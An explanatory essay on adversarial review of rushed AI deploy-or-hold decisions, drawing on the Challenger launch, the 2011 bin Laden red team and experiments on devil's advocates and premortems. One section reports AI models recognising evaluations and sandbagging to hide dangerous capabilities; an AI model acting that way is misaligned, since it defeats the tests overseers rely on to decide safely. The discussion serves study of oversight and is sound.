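# Adversarial review of rushed decisions to deploy or hold an AI system

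## What a deploy-or-hold decision is and how it can be challenged

A deploy-or-hold decision is the choice between putting an AI model into use and holding it back. Only the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose systems, known as frontier AI, face this decision. Their main worries are models that could help someone make a biological weapon, carry out serious cyberattacks or automate AI research. The decision usually comes after weeks or months of testing. Sometimes the people responsible have only days or hours, and any organised review to challenge their judgement has to fit into the same time.

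Holding can take several forms. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the options when a risk is still unacceptable after safeguards: add more safeguards, halt the deployment, or recall a model that is already on the market. A developer can also release a model partially, by admitting users gradually or restricting access. Most large developers have promised in writing to hold in some circumstances. By December 2025, twelve of them had published safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted nine with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development. OpenAI's policy at that date barred the deployment of a model with "High" capabilities until the company had "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A review can challenge the company's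 judgement of what counts as sufficient for a particular model.

### Internal deployment and public release

The decision comes up first at internal deployment, when the developer's own staff and systems start to use the model, and again at public release. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), developers normally use a model internally for weeks or months before a possible release. The internal version can also be riskier, because staff may work with greater capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters than customers do.

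A model deployed inside a company can do damage before its public release because of the access its work gives it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) defines internally deployed models by the privileged tasks they do inside the company, and developers increasingly rely on them for machine-learning engineering and AI research. Outsiders would have trouble noticing any damage, since developers have no standard procedure for reporting on such models. The word "deploy" also doesn't settle whether a rule covers internal use or only public release. In most of the cases that *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examined, the word could mean more than public release, and some definitions expressly included internal use.

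Before a public release, the pressure to hurry comes from an announced launch date or from a rival about to ship something similar. Before internal deployment, it comes from colleagues who want the new model to speed up their own work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, allowed 24 hours for its review of Claude Mythos Preview at this stage. The pressure is greatest during an incident, when a model already in use has started to misbehave and remains deployed while people deliberate.

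### The two errors

A developer can get the decision wrong by releasing a dangerous model or by holding a safe one. Reviews exist to prevent the first error, but the second also harms users, who go without something useful, and staff, who do safety research with a worse tool. The second error is also much harder to detect, because people may discover that a model is dangerous after its release, but a safe model that is held produces almost no evidence that it was safe.

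Suppose that releasing a dangerous model would cause a loss of *L*, that holding a safe one would cause a loss of *C*, and that *p* is the probability that this model is dangerous. Releasing has an expected loss of *p* × *L*, and holding has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *C*. Holding therefore has the lower expected loss whenever *p* is greater than *C* / (*C* + *L*). If *L* is 99 times *C*, the threshold is 1 per cent. Nobody has trustworthy values for these quantities for a frontier model, and the formula treats a hold as permanent when it may last only an afternoon. Still, when *L* is that much larger than *C*, a small chance of danger is reason enough to hold, so a reviewer needs to establish only that small chance to settle the decision.

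The people involved in the decision rarely have incentives that match the formula. A safety team blamed only for disasters will want to hold everything, while a product team blamed only for delays will want to deploy everything.

### Ways of challenging the decision

"Red team" has two meanings here. In model red-teaming, people attack the model to make it fail or misbehave. For example, a tester might pose as a novice and try to persuade a chatbot to explain how to grow a pathogen, despite its safeguards. A decision red team attacks the reasoning and evidence behind a choice. Before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound in Pakistan, US officials asked a small group of analysts to look for other explanations of the evidence that he was living there. The decision to release an AI model can be unsound even if the model withstood every attack in testing, so a decision red team would ask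 whether the testers had enough time, or whether they tested the same snapshot (a saved version from one point in training) that the company now wants to ship.

A devil's advocate is a person assigned to argue against the favoured option, whatever they privately believe. Because the role is assigned, colleagues cannot easily treat the objections as disloyalty, but they also have an excuse to discount them as a performance.

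In a premortem, the group assumes that its plan has already failed and each member explains why. For a release decision, the group might imagine that it is three months later and the company has just withdrawn the model. The exercise needs no designated dissenter and takes little time.

A tabletop exercise is a discussion-based war game. Players act as decision-makers in a scenario that unfolds in stages, and the organisers give them new information, called injects, such as a leaked test result or a rival's announcement. It is best suited to use before the real decision arises, to find out who would call whom and who believes they have the power to stop a deployment.

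A safety case gives reviewers a written argument to attack. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the particular setting in which people will use it. The developer writes the case, and an internal or external reviewer examines it before it goes to the decision-maker. In the paper's sketch of a safety case, the objective is a probability below one in ten million per year of an event that kills a thousand people or more, and the argument is that the model is too weak to cause such an event. Reviewers look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference. Critics object that an adequate case is very hard to write or review, so a bad one gives false assurance. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that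 safety cases work.

The slow alternative is a full pre-deployment assessment, which takes weeks or months and tests the model's capabilities, its alignment (roughly, whether it pursues the aims its developer intended) and its safeguards. For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's report on such tests, covers cyber capabilities and testing by outsiders. Its alignment assessment draws on reports from pilot use, automated monitoring and a review of training data.

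How much any of these challenges can be trusted depends on four properties, and a review can be strong on three and still fail on the other. The first is time, counted from when the reviewers first see the evidence. The second is access to that evidence, which can mean anything from the model and its logs to a set of slides. The third is independence, which depends on who employs the reviewers and what they would lose if they reached a "hold" verdict. The fourth is stop authority, the power to block a deployment rather than only advise against it.

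### Burden of proof and the Challenger teleconference

Reviews rarely end in certainty, so much depends on which side carries the burden of proof, meaning which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. The standard example is from the evening of 27 January 1986, when engineers advised against launching the space shuttle Challenger the next morning. The fullest record is the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission).

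Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, made the shuttle's booster rockets in segments, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints against hot gas. Its engineers met at about 2:30 p.m. Eastern time to discuss a forecast of about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. On the coldest previous launch, a year earlier, the O-rings had been at a calculated 53°F (12°C), and gas had blown past the primary seals more badly than on any other flight. In a teleconference with NASA that began at 8:45 p.m., Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended against launching with O-rings colder than 53°F.

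Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters, attacked the recommendation. George Hardy said he was appalled by it, but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy argued that Thiokol was inventing a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch. When someone asked the engineer Roger Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he could not; he had been trying since October to get data on the resilience of cold O-rings. Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Two engineers, Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept objecting until they saw that nobody was listening. Then a senior executive, Jerald Mason, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers reversed the recommendation. They returned to the line and said that the cold was a concern, the data were inconclusive, and Thiokol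 recommended launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven crew members died.

Inconclusive data had led to a "go". Boisjoly testified that in an ordinary readiness review the contractor had to show that it was safe to fly, but that night the engineers had to show that it was not. Lund described the same reversal to the Commission: "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." No one could have proved it. Richard Feynman, the physicist on the Commission, pointed out that a proof that all the seals would fail would have been wrong, because five of them held. Brian Russell, another of the engineers, says in The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger* that they were actually claiming that the cold raised the risk significantly. In terms of the two errors, the engineers had an argument that *p* was too high, but they were asked to show that it was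 close to one.

The four properties explain much of the rest. The engineers had less than nine hours from their first meeting to the end of the call, and they lacked the data to settle the matter. Their employer had an $800 million contract up for renewal that year and faced a $10 million penalty if its boosters delayed a launch, according to The Public's Radio. Stop authority was less clear-cut. The engineers had none, but after Hardy's remark Thiokol as a company effectively held a veto, and its managers gave it up. The officials with formal power over the launch never heard of the dispute. Gene Thomas, the launch director, testified that he would not have launched if he had had the information about temperature.

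More time for review would not necessarily have helped. NASA had spent weeks on a formal, multi-level readiness process for this flight, and the O-ring problem appeared nowhere in the paperwork, even though Mulloy had waived a launch constraint on the seals for six flights in a row.

In *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (1997) rejects the popular account that managers under schedule pressure knowingly overrode their engineers. She recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that she began by looking for a case of organisational misconduct and changed her mind in the archives. The engineers who protested that night had themselves repeatedly recommended flying with damaged O-rings in earlier years. Each time the damage turned out to be survivable, the working group widened its idea of acceptable risk, a process she named the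 normalization of deviance. She found that some engineers favoured the launch but never testified, and that all but two agreed that the analysis was flawed. Thiokol's engineers had set themselves an early-evening deadline so that NASA could cancel before fuelling began, and they divided up the charts without checking them together. They called for a limit of 53°F, but their charts also included data that the seals would hold at 30°F and evidence of trouble on a flight at 75°F. Vaughan adds that if the managers had believed the launch unsafe, they could have waited for the afternoon, when the forecast was between 40 and 50°F.

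The two accounts collide on some points. Boisjoly testified that no engineer in the room had said a word in favour of launching. The Presidential Commission also faulted Marshall for keeping serious problems to itself, where Vaughan found that its managers had followed every launch decision rule. Participants even dispute that the burden of proof moved. Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), writing with Boisjoly himself, quote an earlier remark of Russell's that the call was very much like a normal readiness review. They still find it hard to see how NASA could have thought the shuttle ready below the boosters' 40°F certification limit, unless it presumed success in the absence of proof of failure. (Mulloy's answer was that the limit applied to the propellant, which was at 55°F.)

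But for reviews, Vaughan's correction makes the main problem worse. NASA's safety rules included hard adversarial questioning to expose weak arguments for flying. That night, the same questioning, applied in good faith to a weak argument for waiting, helped to launch the shuttle. Vaughan concludes that NASA was right to demand numbers for a "go", but should have accepted worry and hunches as enough for a "no-go". She also doubts that adversarial argument suited a situation with so little data, and suggests that a cooperative session might have worked better. Poor communication also contributed to the failure. When the call resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, but didn't ask each engineer by name, which would have taken a minute or two. Nobody spoke, and Russell still regrets his silence. People at the other sites did not know that the engineers still objected, and the engineers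 did not know that during the break Marshall's top decision-maker had been listing the people to call to cancel the launch.

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. The reviewer presumes, as Buhl and colleagues put it, that the system is unsafe unless the developer argues convincingly otherwise. A policy based on capability thresholds can put the burden on either side. If a model counts as below the threshold until a test shows that it has crossed it, the burden falls on the testers, as it did on Boisjoly before the Challenger launch.

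### Models that recognise a test

Unlike an O-ring, an AI model may recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behave better than it would in use. It may also sandbag, or deliberately underperform on a test, which would make a dangerous capability look absent. Anthropic's researchers looked for evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos Preview by examining its internal workings as well as its answers. They found that it privately considered the possibility of a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts from their main behavioural test suite, according to the system card as quoted on a personal wiki's page, *Claude Mythos Preview*. That figure does not mean that the model changed its behaviour in those transcripts. But both problems limit any test of a model, long or short, and they weaken clean results in particular, so a reviewer who hears that the tests found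 nothing has to ask whether they would have found anything in a model that knew it was being tested.

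## The red team before the 2011 bin Laden raid

On 1 May 2011, US special forces flew to a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, without knowing whether Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, was inside. He was, and they killed him. President Barack Obama had ordered the raid after a red team re-examined the evidence and was more doubtful than the CIA that bin Laden was there. Unlike the engineers' doubts about Challenger, the red team's doubts reached the person who could call off the mission.

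The investigation itself was not rushed. Officials reviewed the intelligence about 40 times between August 2010 and April 2011, according to Allison in *How It Went Down* (2012). In August 2010 the CIA traced two brothers, former couriers of bin Laden's, to a house with walls up to 18 feet high and no telephone or internet connection. Panetta, then the CIA's director, and Bash, his chief of staff, write in *The Former Head of the CIA on Managing the Hunt for Bin Laden* (2016) that some of the occupants never left. One man walked in circles in the courtyard every day, but the CIA had no clear photograph of him. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2014) that the house could also have belonged to another terrorist, a drug dealer or a rich recluse.

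The red team's review was short and came at the end of a long investigation, because the decision became urgent only then. Admiral William McRaven, who planned and commanded the raid, wanted a dark night and air cool enough for his modified helicopters. He recalls in CTC Sentinel's *A View from the CT Foxhole* that missing the first half of May would have meant waiting about four months, with the risk of a leak throughout. Nicholas Rasmussen, then a White House counterterrorism official, says in the same interview that the CIA had told the president not to expect a much clearer picture in the coming weeks.

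### Who reviewed the evidence, and with what instructions

According to McRaven, Obama asked Michael Leiter, the director of the National Counterterrorism Center, to red-team the CIA's intelligence. The centre was separate from the CIA and drew its staff from across the government. On one of the last Wednesdays in April, Leiter told a White House meeting that the chance the man was bin Laden was between 40 and 60 per cent. If that was 27 April, Obama had two days to consider it before he gave the order on Friday the 29th. The Associated Press (2011), citing a television documentary, reported that the reviewers were doubtful mainly because they didn't believe bin Laden would risk having so many visitors.

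McRaven does not say how many reviewers there were, how long they had, or whether any of them had worked on the original case. The Associated Press describes terrorism experts taking a fresh look, and HuffPost, reviewing Peter Bergen's book *Manhunt*, mentions analysts from other agencies. Both descriptions suggest that the reviewers were new to the case, but neither confirms it. The planners left few written records. Rasmussen remembers meetings with no written agendas, after which participants could not brief their own staff, and both he and McRaven warn that their memories may have blurred the order of events. Secrecy was also a reason to keep the team small. Allison explains that each extra person reduced the chance that officials would overlook something but increased the chance of a leak.

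The reviewers worked from the intelligence the CIA had already collected. They could reread it and question the CIA's inferences, but they had no clearer photograph than the CIA did.

Accounts of the red team's instructions conflict. McRaven describes a review of the intelligence. WHYY's *Obama's decision-making on bin-Laden raid*, retelling Bergen, describes an assignment to convince the White House that the raid was a bad idea and to give every reason to think that bin Laden wasn't there. Friedman and Zeckhauser also treat the reviewers as devil's advocates. The reviewers' "40 per cent" was their own estimate if they had to assess the evidence, but if they had to argue against the CIA, it reflects how strong a case they could make, and nobody can tell from it what they believed.

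The government had used other forms of assigned dissent that avoided this ambiguity. According to HuffPost, the CIA's own analysts had orders to start again and argue the opposite of their conclusion. Zenko's *Red Teaming Nuclear Intelligence* quotes former CIA director Michael Hayden recalling that in 2007 the agency gave its data on a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria to a team of contrarians and told them to build a case that it was something else. A decision-maker can check such a team's alternative explanation against the evidence without asking how sincerely the team believes it.

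### The range put before the president

The reported probabilities range from 30 or 40 per cent to 95 per cent, depending on the source. Friedman and Zeckhauser take the highest figure from the journalist Mark Bowden, who attributed it to the leader of the CIA team. The Indonesian newspaper Kompas (2011) described a CIA analyst called "John" as always bullish, but put his confidence no higher than 80 per cent. Bob Woodward also reported on Leiter's own view, as quoted in emptywheel's *WH Stenographer* (2011).

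| Person or group | Probability that bin Laden was there | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Leader of the CIA team | up to 95% | Friedman and Zeckhauser, citing Bowden |
| "John", CIA analyst | up to 80% | Kompas |
| Leon Panetta, CIA director | 80% | Allison |
| Michael Morell, CIA deputy director | 60% | Allison; Friedman and Zeckhauser |
| Red team | 40% to 60% | CTC Sentinel |
| Michael Leiter, head of the reviewing centre | about 40% | Allison; emptywheel, quoting Woodward |
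| Robert Gates, defence secretary, and Joe Biden, vice-president | well below 40% | Allison |

The dates in these accounts conflict. Friedman and Zeckhauser attribute the lowest estimate that Obama heard to the red team, but they take their range from a meeting in March, and McRaven and the Associated Press both place the review in the last days before the raid. Allison mentions Leiter's 40 per cent alongside an order that Obama gave on 29 March. People may have merged several meetings in memory, or Leiter may have already been at 40 per cent before his reviewers reported. In that case, a sceptic led the review from the start, and its figure was a less independent check than it looked.

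The people who heard these estimates responded differently. McRaven heard "40 per cent" and assumed that the mission was off, although Leiter had also said 60 in the same statement. Panetta had concluded months earlier that the American public would support an operation even at 50-50 odds, according to *US Rolled Dice in bin Laden Raid*. Morell stayed at 60 per cent because he remembered the intelligence on Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction, and he told the others that the circumstantial case for those weapons had been stronger than this one.

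Obama complained that he was getting "probabilities that disguised uncertainty" and called the matter 50-50. He then turned to the choice of method. An air strike would have risked fewer Americans, but it might have left no way to tell who had died. Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, favoured a raid because it would produce a body and DNA. Doubt about the man's identity was thus one reason to choose a raid.

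### Combining the estimates

Friedman and Zeckhauser think the president could have got more out of these numbers. They argue that a range of probabilities always implies a single probability for someone choosing between actions. Suppose you have to draw a marble from one of two urns without knowing which, and 40 per cent of the marbles are red in one and 80 per cent in the other. If the urns are equally likely, your chance of drawing red is ½ × 0.40 + ½ × 0.80 = 0.60. If you think the higher estimate is twice as credible as the lower, your chance is ⅓ × 0.40 + ⅔ × 0.80, or about 0.67. Acting on any other number would contradict your own opinion of the two estimates.

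With equal weights, the same method combines estimates of 40, 60, 80 and 95 per cent into 69 per cent, well above Obama's 50-50. Friedman told WUSF (2014) that by calling it a coin flip the president had implicitly given the most weight to the least credible estimates. The two authors suspect that caution had influenced the probability. Caution belongs in the judgement of how bad a failed raid would be, and adjusting the probability for it as well counts the same worry twice. In the formula for holding or releasing a model, that judgement corresponds to the losses *L* and *C*, and the probability is *p*.

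*The Point Of Probabilities*, an essay on the economist John Kay's website, rejects the claim that Obama concluded the odds were about even, and describes a president who had to decide without knowing. In an oral history quoted by Perry in *Lessons from the Osama bin Laden raid*, Gates remembered Obama's remark as "It's a 50/50 crapshoot any way you look at it", which sounds more like a way to end an argument about numbers than an estimate. This is a reason to avoid the phrase, since a listener cannot tell whether the speaker finds the evidence evenly balanced or has given up on weighing it. Friedman and Zeckhauser cite research showing that people fall back on "fifty-fifty" when a question is complicated, whatever the evidence, and that intelligence forecasts of 50 per cent tend to be especially inaccurate.

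Friedman and Zeckhauser recommend a plain average only when all the estimates deserve equal credit. They would give the red team's estimate less weight because they believe its instructions biased it downwards. Leaving it out raises the average from 69 per cent for all four estimates to 78 per cent for the other three. The right weight depends on what the reviewers were told to do, and the accounts conflict on that point.

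Averaging can also go badly wrong when reviewers have seen different evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine two analysts who both initially put the chance of a war at 5 per cent. One learns of secret arms imports and moves to 30 per cent. The other learns of unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40. The average is 35, but an analyst who knew both facts should give a higher estimate than either. If the two clues are independent, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence) gives about 84 per cent. In the Abbottabad debate, by contrast, Morell said that the participants were all looking at the same things and differed because of their past experience. Four opinions on the same file are not four separate pieces of evidence, and the reviewers all lack any information the file leaves out.

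Averaging the estimates also discards the reasons behind them. Reviewers can examine the claim that there were "too many visitors" by asking who came, how often, and whether bin Laden had tolerated visitors before, but not once the claim has been reduced to a 40 per cent estimate that lowers the average by nine points.

Friedman and Zeckhauser want advisers to give the decision-maker one probability and, separately, a statement of how far new information might move it, which they call responsiveness. Suppose two cases both stand at 60 per cent. In one, a photograph due tomorrow could push the figure to 95 or to 10, so waiting makes sense. In the other, nothing new will arrive for months, and waiting only adds risk. Abbottabad in late April was close to the second case. Reporting responsiveness is more useful than the usual labels of low, medium and high confidence, since Friedman and Zeckhauser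 (2017) observe in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* that analysts and decision-makers often struggle to define "confidence". In a deploy-or-hold decision, each reviewer would similarly give a probability that the model is dangerous, the main reason for it, and an estimate of how far another week of testing could shift it.

Probably none of this would have changed much in 2011. Obama ordered the raid while describing the odds as even, so a chance of about 50 per cent was evidently enough for him. By that standard, he would have given the same order at 50, 69 or 78 per cent. Only a discovery that lowered the probability far below 50 per cent could have stopped the mission, and the reviewers found nothing of that kind.

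### Judging the review by the raid

Bin Laden was in the house, so the red team's estimate was further from the truth than the CIA's. Its main objection was also mistaken. Panetta and Bash write that the CIA had to drop several beliefs before it could take the lead seriously, including the belief that bin Laden would think it unsafe to live with other families whose children went out to school every day. The reviewers' worry about visitors is close to that belief. The new reviewers may have brought back an assumption that the original team had already questioned and abandoned.

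This evidence still does not show that the review failed. A good forecaster who gives 40 per cent to each of ten events should expect about four of them to happen, so one event cannot show whether 40 per cent was a sound estimate. Friedman and Zeckhauser note that analysts seldom state their probabilities in a form that anyone could score over many cases. Morell also remembered that people had been confident about Iraq, on what he considered better circumstantial evidence, and had been wrong.

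The success of the raid is equally poor evidence in the review's favour. Obama went ahead in spite of the review, and nothing suggests that he would have held back without it. The mission also nearly failed for reasons unrelated to the intelligence. One helicopter lost lift and came down inside the compound, and the force needed a backup that Obama had insisted on. If bin Laden had been elsewhere, the red team would now be remembered for giving a warning that the president ignored, even though its report and the evidence behind it would have been the same.

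The case for the review depends on what people knew in April 2011. It gave the president a sceptical assessment from outside the CIA, which had built the case for the raid, while he could still cancel. It also tested the CIA's claim. The reviewers looked for weaknesses and put the probability that the claim was true near one half, which mildly supports it if they were trying hard to disprove it.

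Participants say the wider process of challenge gave them confidence. In oral histories quoted by Perry, John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, says that he and the CIA's analysts had "intellectually challenged, reviewed, interrogated the information", and that when the president asked, he could answer without hesitation that he was very confident. Mullen calls dissenting views one of a decision-maker's greatest strengths. Gates opposed the raid at first and later telephoned to support it, but his own under-secretaries had changed his mind.

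Brennan, though, is describing months of questioning by people who knew the case well, and his confidence didn't come from the red team, which reported more doubt than he felt. Confidence is also an ambiguous benefit, because people feel surer of a conclusion that has withstood criticism, whether it was sound or the critics missed the flaw. We can't distinguish these possibilities from one raid, which is why laboratory experiments on assigned dissent are useful.

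## Experiments on devil's advocates, premortems and time pressure

Experimenters can give the same case to many groups, assign a critic to only some of them, and compare the results, which nobody could do with the Abbottabad decision. Management researchers and psychologists have run such experiments since the 1970s. Most measured how good a group's reasoning looked to expert raters, or how confident its members felt. Very few checked whether the group was right, so the findings are limited evidence about deploy-or-hold decisions.

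### Assigned dissent compared with no dissent

The best-known comparison is by Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986), in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*. They gave small groups of MBA students a business case and had them work in one of three ways. Consensus groups talked until they reached a decision everyone could accept. In devil's advocacy groups, half the members drew up a plan and the other half criticised it. In dialectical inquiry groups, the critics also built a rival plan on opposite assumptions, and the two sides debated. Raters then scored each group's recommendations and the assumptions behind them.

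Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy both produced better recommendations and assumptions than consensus, and dialectical inquiry produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were happier, accepted the decision more readily and were keener to work together again. This matters if the same people must carry out an unwelcome hold the next morning.

Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, compared each group's work with the average of its members' individual work, because a group might score well simply by having clever members. Groups that used either conflict method did significantly better than their members' average, but consensus groups did not.

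It is much less clear which conflict method is better. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro got the opposite result to the 1986 experiment when they gave 25 groups a loosely defined planning task (*Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*). Devil's advocacy produced the better assumptions, but the groups took longer to finish their plans. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) tested business students and experienced managers in a business simulation and found that dialectical inquiry led to better long-term positions than devil's advocacy or consensus. Participants also liked it more, contrary to the earlier experiments. In a release decision the choice may matter little, because the rival plan is usually obvious (hold the model, or release it to fewer people) and a devil's advocate will argue for it anyway.

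Charles Schwenk combined the experiments on devil's advocacy in a 1990 meta-analysis. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), it found that individuals exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than those who were not. But the usual comparison was weak. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, describe it as an expert-based approach in which the decision-maker gets advice that nobody argues against. The pooled result therefore favours having a critic over having none, but it doesn't show that an hour with a devil's advocate is better than another hour of testing.

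By contrast, De Dreu and Weingart's meta-analysis of studies of working teams found that teams with more conflict about the task tended to perform worse. This is a correlation, and failing teams probably argue more, but it is still a reason to doubt that conflict is good for groups in general. In the experiments, the argument had a set form and end, and the critics had been told to criticise, so nobody had to wonder why a colleague was objecting.

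### Role-played and authentic dissent

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubts that assigned dissent is a good substitute for genuine dissent. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes her test. Each participant took a position on how much compensation someone should receive, then saw the arguments of three supposed fellow group members. The experimenters had written all the arguments in advance. Two members always agreed with the participant that the sum should be low. In some conditions the third, person B, argued for a high one. Some participants believed B meant it, and others knew the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were identical in both cases, so any difference in the participants' thinking had to come from what they believed about B.

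Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a devil's advocate mainly produced more support for the view they already held, which is close to the opposite of what an organisation wants from the role. Those who had faced authentic dissent considered more sides.

One explanation was that participants did not know what the devil's advocate thought. To test this, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared authentic dissent with three versions of the role, in which the group knew that the advocate privately agreed with the assigned position, knew that the advocate disagreed, or did not know. Authentic dissent beat all three on this study's measure, the quantity and quality of the solutions that people proposed.

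The result for the first version is surprising, because the advocate really held the view and everyone knew it, yet the role still weakened the effect. Insincerity therefore can't be the whole explanation. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that you can't argue with someone who is pretending. When people with a real opinion are pressed, they may give ground or refuse to, and colleagues have to work out why. Colleagues learn nothing when someone playing a role refuses, because that person would have said the same whatever the evidence. A manager who discovers that one tester has serious doubts about a model would therefore be unwise to appoint that tester as the official devil's advocate, because colleagues would then take a real warning as part of the role.

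Nemeth's results are compatible with the earlier ones because the two lines of research used different comparisons. Schweiger's groups with assigned critics did better than groups with none, while Nemeth's did worse than groups with a sincere dissenter. Sincere dissent may therefore be best and assigned dissent second best. The procedures also differed, since Schweiger's critics examined an actual plan that the planners then had to revise in response, while the participant in Nemeth's compensation experiment could read B's arguments and move on. An assigned critic seems more likely to be useful when somebody must answer the criticism in writing.

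Nemeth also stresses in the same interview that a majority draws its power from being unanimous, and that one challenger frees other people to speak even when the challenger is wrong. Perhaps an assigned critic could provide this weaker benefit without being sincere, by making it less awkward to be the second person to object. The experiments with preprogrammed arguments could not have shown this effect, because the two colleagues who agreed with the participant were fictional and had no doubts to reveal.

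Nobody can order people to disagree sincerely. If every member of a safety team believes the model is ready, the team can either assign a critic or go without one. Sincere objections can also fail to change the decision, as when OpenAI overruled testers and released an update to its GPT-4o model.

### How to run a premortem

A premortem avoids the problem of the pretender by giving everyone the same role. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised it in a two-page article, and the procedure has changed little since. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, sets it out as follows:

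1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the plan has failed spectacularly. The failure is a fact for the purposes of the exercise, and nobody may dispute it.
3. Each person spends a few minutes alone writing down every reason for the failure, especially reasons that would normally be impolitic to mention. A training sheet from the US National Weather Service allows three minutes.
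4. Going round the room, each person reads out one reason that nobody has given yet. The project manager goes first, and the round continues until the team has recorded every reason.
5. After the session the project manager goes through the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

Klein describes a project to supply military air-campaign planners with new algorithms. One team member, who had sat silently through a long kickoff meeting, said in the premortem that one of the algorithms would take hours to run on some of the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. The premortem gave both the team member and the developers an excuse to share information the project needed.

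The last step of the premortem needs changing for a deploy-or-hold decision. Klein wrote for project managers who had already decided to go ahead and wanted a better plan. If the same manager decides which reasons for failure matter, the exercise can improve a release but is unlikely to stop one. The list would have to go to whoever has the authority to stop the release, and that person would need to be told that some of the failures may not be fixable in the time available.

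### The claim of 30 per cent

Klein cites one piece of research to support the method. He says Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found in 1989 that people who imagine a future event has already happened become 30 per cent better able to "correctly identify reasons" for it. Consultants and management writers have repeated this claim ever since.

Collins, in *The premortem*, compares Klein's sentence with the original 1989 experiments. Mitchell and her colleagues asked people to explain events, telling some that the event had definitely happened and others only that it might. Those told it had happened gave about 30 per cent more reasons. The researchers did not assess how good the reasons were, so the experiments do not support the word "correctly", which Klein added. This matters a lot in a review, because a reviewer who lists thirteen reasons for a model's failure instead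 of ten has learned something only if at least one of the extra three is plausible and new.

Later experiments compared the premortem with other exercises for finding problems. In one, 72 people evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task, using either a premortem or a worst-case scenario. The two methods produced about the same number of reasons and solutions, though of different kinds. In a follow-up with 82 people and an unfamiliar, complex plan, the premortem produced more reasons. So a premortem can increase the number of reasons people find, but the gain depends on the task and on what the group would have done instead.

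### Confidence and accuracy

The most consistent effect of a premortem is to reduce people's confidence in the plan. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 university students to assess a plan for responding to an outbreak of H1N1 flu. They assigned each student to a premortem, a list of pros and cons, a list of cons only, an open critique, or a control condition. According to Collins, the premortem reduced confidence about twice as much as either kind of list. After the premortem group proposed solutions to the problems they had found, their confidence rose again, by more than in any other condition.

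Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop with 53 students, who judged a university's plan to make everyone change their passwords after a security breach. One group imagined that the plan had failed, one imagined that it had succeeded, and a control group did an unrelated task. Only the premortem group differed from the control group. The effect size was *d* = 0.81, or about four-fifths of a standard deviation, which is large by the usual conventions in psychology. A second experiment with 43 students found no significant difference between doing the exercise alone and in a group, but a sample that small could easily miss one.

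Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident. They often are, and this is the usual argument for the method. But in both experiments everyone judged the same plan, and the researchers never carried it out, so we can't tell from the results whether a premortem lowers confidence in bad plans more than in good ones. If it lowers confidence in every plan by the same amount, the drop contains no information about any particular plan. Suppose a safety team puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 5 per cent, does a premortem, and now says 15. If the threshold for holding is 10 per cent, the premortem has changed the decision from deploying to holding. It should do so only if somebody can point to a reason on the list that the team had not already considered. The recovery in confidence in Veinott's experiment calls for the same caution, because students became surer of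 the plan after writing down solutions that nobody had tested.

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in all. Participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals, or solved anagrams. Some imagined doing badly, while others imagined doing well or imagined the result without being told whether it was good or bad. Some of the studies also had a control group that wasn't asked to imagine anything. Imagining failure reduced confidence, especially compared with imagining success. It also made people more likely to blame causes outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck. It did not make them more likely to take action, such as researching further or revising a prediction.

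These were individuals thinking about their own performance, whereas Klein's method is for teams trying to improve a plan. Still, a team at an AI company could plausibly show the same tendency. When explaining its own model's failure, it might write about an unusually skilled attacker or a rival that made it rush, and leave out the test it skipped. A facilitator could counter this by requiring at least one reason that is the team's own fault, although Gandhi did not test this.

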